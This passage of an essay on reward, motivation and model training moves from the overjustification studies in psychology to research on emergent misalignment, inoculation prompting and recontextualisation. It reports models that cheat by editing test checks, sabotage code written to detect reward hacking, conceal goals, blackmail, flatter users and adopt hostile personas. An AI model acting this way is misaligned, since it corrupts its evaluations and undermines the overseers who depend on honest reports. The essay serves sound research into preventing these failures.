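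Turner's account predicts that the models trained with perfect checks would finish the work even when doing so earned no reward. If they took the unearned pass, that would count strongly against his account. If only the models trained with faulty checks took it, the selection argument would gain support. If only models trained on text about AI training took it, that text would be at least part of the cause. Building a capable model from filtered text would be expensive, and a small one might never infer that it was being graded. Researchers could therefore conclude little about a large model from a small one that ignored the reward.

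## Whether a learner's understanding of why it is rewarded changes what it learns

Højmark and colleagues changed what language models believed about their graders and found that the models' behaviour changed too. A learner's beliefs might also matter earlier, while it is being rewarded. If so, two learners could do the same thing, receive the same reward and learn different things from it. Psychologists tested this on people decades before anyone tried it on language models.

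### Paying people for what they already enjoy

Edward Deci (1971), in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, asked 24 students to build shapes from puzzle pieces in three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, and the students could carry on with the puzzle, read a magazine or do nothing. Deci measured how long they kept working on the puzzle without pay during those eight minutes.

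| Average time on the puzzle | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 248 seconds | 314 seconds | 199 seconds |
| Never paid | 214 seconds | 206 seconds | 242 seconds |

Between the first and third sessions, the paid students' time fell by about 50 seconds and the unpaid students' time rose by 28. With only 12 students in each group, the difference was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level.

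Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) came closer to isolating the learner's understanding in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*. They chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw to win a certificate with a ribbon, others received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest neither expected nor received one. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out in the classroom and offered no reward. The children who had drawn to win the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 18.1 per cent for those who had received it as a surprise and 16.7 per cent for those who had received nothing.

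The researchers called this the overjustification effect. A child who draws with no prize on offer can explain her drawing only by her liking for it. If somebody has promised her a certificate, she may conclude that she was drawing to get it. A surprise certificate can't have this effect because it comes too late to explain why she drew. Disappointment when the money stopped could account for Deci's result, but it explains less well why expected and surprise certificates had such different effects.

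### Control or information

Deci and his colleague Richard Ryan proposed instead that people can experience a reward as control or as information. A person who feels controlled by a reward loses some of her sense of having chosen the activity, and her interest falls. If the reward shows her that she is good at something, her interest can rise. In another of Deci's 1971 experiments, students who received praise instead of money kept up their interest better than students who received no praise.

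Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how general the harm is. *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1994) combined 96 studies and concluded that rewards did not generally reduce interest, with harm mainly when people expected a material reward just for doing a task. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) replied with 128 studies, measuring how much people did an activity once they were free to choose. Rewards for taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28, while praise raised it by 0.33. Praise could also do harm when the person giving it made it sound like a demand, for instance by telling people that they had done as they should.

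Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then combined 145 studies in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* and found that rewards raised interest in dull tasks, while the effect on enjoyable tasks depended on what people had to do to earn the reward. Both sides accept that promising someone a prize just for taking part in something she enjoys tends to reduce her interest afterwards. They disagree most about rewards for doing well, which put pressure on people but also show them that they are competent. The children who kept eating a disliked vegetable after their stickers stopped fit either view, because they had little interest in the vegetable to lose.

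### When the request explains the act

A language model's answers depend on its prompt, so giving a reason for an act in the prompt can change what the model learns from a reward for that act. A stated reason can also matter in supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a model to imitate example answers without using rewards.

The clearest early evidence came from supervised fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes, which the user had not asked for and the model did not mention. The model then gave harmful advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20 per cent of its answers to a set of open questions were harmful or hostile. Researchers call this spread from a narrow kind of bad conduct to many others emergent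 misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure programs, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a harmless reason, such as teaching a class about security. They found no broad misconduct in this model, and suggested that the request explained the code without the need to assume bad intentions.

The inference resembles a dog's about what its owner wants. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the assistant it is playing is malicious. It predicts that a malicious assistant would put a security hole in half its programs, and that an ordinary one would do so by mistake in one program out of a hundred. Each insecure program in the training data then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so one example raises the probability to 34 per cent and two raise it to 96. If the user asked for the hole, both kinds of assistant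 would supply it, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. The training algorithm never does this calculation, but a model trained to predict text may come to behave as if it did. A child who discounts her liking for drawing because she was promised a certificate would be reasoning in the same way about a harmless trait.

### Learning to cheat in realistic training

Reward hacking can have the same effect as insecure code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early so that the tests never run. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Claude's training that they knew allowed these cheats.

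Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It co-operated with malicious users, and when researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about concealing harmful ones in about half its responses. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), ordinary safety training removed the problem in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the misconduct remained in tests where the model acted on its own.

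MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model in the training prompt that the cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The rewards and the cheats stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the prompt changed what the model learned from them. Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and told it about the available cheats. Models that learned to cheat became more likely to blackmail, frame a colleague and misbehave in other ways. When the prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still cheated, but scored about as well on these measures as models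 that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in a 2026 replication with other models.

### Asking for the behaviour nobody wants

The technique is called inoculation prompting. Two teams developed it independently, using supervised fine-tuning, and published their results in October 2025. A developer identifies the unwanted behaviour in the training examples and writes an instruction telling the model to produce it. She adds the instruction to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged and trains as usual. When training ends, she removes the instruction.

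In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily the model learns both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English and still often used capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with ordinary letters. In another test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the instruction about Spanish to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

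The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". The model learned to write insecure code but seldom misbehaved elsewhere. Training on harmless but eccentric answers about art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some misconduct, and the instruction worked there too.

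In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could learn something useful from flawed examples. They trained a small Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by returning the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It had apparently learned to write Python and follow the request without learning to cheat. The researchers also reduced flattery in maths tutoring, insults in replies to online posts, and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews.

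Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the examples less surprising. In the simplest case, training on an example raises the model's score for an act in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that act. Suppose a model cheats 5 per cent of the time normally and 90 per cent of the time when told to. Training on an example of cheating then raises the score for cheating in proportion to 0.95 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. The instruction therefore makes the example change the model much less, so the model's general behaviour is less likely to change.

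If reduced surprise explains the protection, the instructions that bring out a behaviour most strongly before training should protect best against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well it protected, in four comparisons. In a fifth, the model ignored every instruction to cheat before training, so they could not use this method to choose between instructions. For the Mixtral model, one of their best prompts was an example of a cheating solution. It also brought out no cheating before training, which suggests that surprise isn't the whole explanation.

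The calculation with 1 − p doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because the examples aren't fixed as they are in supervised training. The instruction also affects how often the model cheats and is rewarded for it, so a model told to cheat may learn to do so sooner.

### Answering under one instruction and learning under another

Recontextualisation avoids encouraging bad answers while the model is writing them. Azarbal and colleagues introduced it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). The model first answers a prompt that discourages the unwanted behaviour, for example by asking for a general solution instead of one that fits only the tests. The usual grader, with all its faults, scores the answer. The algorithm then replaces the prompt with one that permits the behaviour and updates the model as though it had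 been answering that prompt. In symbols, the answer y comes from

π(y | discouraging prompt),

but the update is

Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(y | permissive prompt),

where A is the answer's advantage.

With the prompt that discourages cheating, the model cheats less, so the grader rewards fewer cheats. Good answers then teach the model to behave well even when the prompt allows cheating, and any remaining cheats can be attributed to that permission. Azarbal and colleagues report that this method kept models from learning to put evaluation scores ahead of useful answers, write code that fitted only faulty tests, lie to users or flatter them.

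*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), from the same group, changed the context in the opposite direction. The researchers told a model to cheat, discarded the solutions in which it did, then removed the instruction and trained the model on the honest solutions. The model then cheated more, even though every example was a correct solution. Its reasoning in those examples still reflected the instruction to cheat, and without the instruction, that reasoning looked like the model's own inclination.

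Changing the prompt after the model has answered may not always work. Dubiński and colleagues point out that MacDiarmid's team also rewrote finished episodes so that the prompt permitted cheating, then trained a model to imitate them. The model still misbehaved, especially when acting on its own. Unlike in Azarbal and colleagues' method, the episodes had not come from a prompt that discouraged cheating.

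### A cue for cheating or a kind of assistant

An inoculated model may have learned only that a particular sentence means it should cheat. Or it may have learned that the assistant it is playing does odd things when a user asks for them. These explanations often predict the same behaviour.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) favour the simpler explanation. In their experiments, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the file that checks the solution. The training reward depends only on whether the check passes, but the researchers can work out separately whether the arithmetic is right. They first trained models on solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2 per cent of which cheated, and then used reinforcement learning. Without any countermeasure, Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96 per cent of the problems.

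To test inoculation, Khalifa and colleagues told the model during training that it could rewrite the check to accept anything. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never after the researchers removed it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the behaviour depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply absorbed it. But a model that had learned "I cheat when people ask me to" would also stop cheating once the instruction was gone.

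The next table compares what each explanation predicts in this case and in three others.

| Test | A cue for cheating | A lesson about the assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction, keep the task | Cheating stops | Cheating stops | It nearly stops |
| Train with an irrelevant instruction | Any distinctive text might confine the behaviour | No protection | Little or no protection |
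| Train without an instruction, then ask about other subjects | Little spread | Misconduct spreads | It often spreads |
| Train with a harmless reason, then repeat it with other questions | No wider misconduct | No wider misconduct | Some models misbehave |

The evidence on irrelevant instructions counts against the idea that models simply learn to associate the act with a piece of text. Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless string of characters and a sentence about writing code that nearly matched a successful instruction but did not mention errors. Neither prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise got much worse results from unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in the programming language C#.

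The spread of cheating to other tasks also suggests that models learn more than one specific trick. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on the number puzzle without inoculation, it was tested on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The share of its passing solutions that cheated was 38 per cent, up from 3 per cent before training. In the puzzle it had cheated by rewriting the check, but on HumanEval it wrote in the answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had acquired a tendency to exploit rewards. They did not report how inoculated models behaved on HumanEval, which would have tested their conclusion about prompts better than removing the instruction from the same puzzle.

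The last row of the table is a problem for both explanations. Dubiński and colleagues retrained models on insecure programs that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions. But when the researchers surrounded those questions with wording like that of the training requests, 7.1 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, even though the researchers stated that the answer would not contain deliberate errors. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent. GPT-4.1 expressed contempt for women when asked about gender roles, which would not follow from learning only to write insecure code on request. And if the harmless reason had fully explained the code, the model would have had nothing bad to learn about the assistant.

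Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a different character for each context. Training then has a general effect on the assistant and a separate effect that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data. Inoculation reduces the general effect but can leave the separate one in place. This account fits the results better than either simple explanation, but makes it harder to predict which prompts will bring out the bad character.

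### Permission that leaks into use

A prompt can bring out behaviour learned in training without asking for anything bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model then behaved badly when told to be a "maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not. In another experiment, they trained the model on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. When it was included, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character sometimes had the same effect.

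A developer who tested only ordinary questions would miss all this. She might also struggle to guess what to test, since users could use similar words for innocent reasons.

Training a model to give wrong answers on request can have smaller side effects when the model writes the training answers itself, as it does in most reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When they repeated the instruction with other questions, 21.6 per cent of answers were harmful or hostile if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on a model's own answers, called on-policy training, also reduced the side effects in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

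Training on written reasoning helped too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers, it misbehaved 18.4 per cent of the time when the instruction returned. This fell to 3.1 per cent when the examples included reasoning, typically with a statement that the user wanted a wrong answer. It was 6.3 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the answers that followed from it, so the reasoning itself explains only part of the improvement. These experiments used supervised training, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test for leaks after full reinforcement learning. They think on-policy training and reasoning may help explain why inoculation worked so well for Anthropic.

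Inoculation has other drawbacks. The developer has to know which behaviour to expect, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues reduced flattery by telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour when asked. Early results in two of their settings suggested that protection weakens with longer training, perhaps because the model stops taking the instruction at face value.

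A model that practises cheating may also get less practice at the task. In the number puzzle, inoculation lowered the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved without cheating early in training, and the share only partly recovered. Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began. The model then solved about 78 per cent of the problems and hardly ever cheated. Penalising cheating during training also preserved the model's ability to solve problems, and the heaviest penalty cut cheating on HumanEval from 38 to 15 per cent. Developers who can detect cheating therefore have good alternatives to permitting it. In this environment, a program could detect it by checking whether the model had altered the files, but many real tasks have no such simple test.

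### Beliefs that come before the reward

If the reason for an act matters, developers might hope to teach it once, before rewarded training begins, instead of repeating it in every prompt. Jose and Stastny tried this by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then spoke more favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debates and approved more of its own cheating solutions.

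The model nevertheless became more misaligned when it learned to cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. An instruction in the prompt still generally helped, although one version that had worked on the original model became unreliable.

Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and bad conduct instead of replacing it. When they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, a connection the model had not made before, the model adopted those opinions after learning to cheat. The documents also made the model start cheating sooner, so the extra practice may account for some of the added misconduct. Either way, a model's stated view of an act poorly predicted what it would learn from being rewarded for it. An instruction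 may work where documents fail because it is present when the model earns the reward.

### Labelling the quality of the feedback

Developers could also describe the grader without telling the model to misbehave. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, label each training example with the kind of judge that will evaluate the answer. After training, they give the model a label for a better judge than any it has seen. This method is meant to teach the model how its answers should depend on the judge, whereas inoculation is meant to separate the bad behaviour from ordinary use.

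In one of their two experiments, they trained a Llama model on political articles written for progressive or conservative judges, with labels giving the judge's views, and then told it that its judge was unbiased. It treated the two sides even-handedly in 64.8 per cent of paired questions, compared with 49.8 per cent for a model trained without labels. Labels assigned at random gave no benefit. But the model had scored 82.0 per cent before training on the biased articles, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop. Another weakness is that language models from the same family wrote the articles and scored the answers.

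The other experiment used reinforcement learning. A user proposed an answer to a simple addition problem, and the model said whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measured how suggestible the judge was. During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the model could see from the label how suggestible the judge was.

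Without the label, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so the model has no incentive to correct the user. With the label, it can learn that correction earns more when s is below 1 and agreement earns more when s is above 1. Harris and colleagues then gave it a label of zero suggestibility, which it had never seen in training. False agreement fell from 47.9 per cent without labels to 21.6 per cent with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. These figures are averages over nine runs, of which six learned to use the label and three stayed sycophantic.

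This is promising, but half of the training labels described judges who already rewarded honesty more than agreement, so the model had to extend a pattern it had seen rather than discover honesty from feedback that always rewarded flattery. In harder tasks, developers may not know how their feedback is wrong, so they may be unable to label it accurately. Harris and colleagues answer that describing how one gives feedback should be easier than giving perfect feedback. They also acknowledge that a model might not believe in the ideal judge, and might keep answering for the judges that had actually rewarded it.
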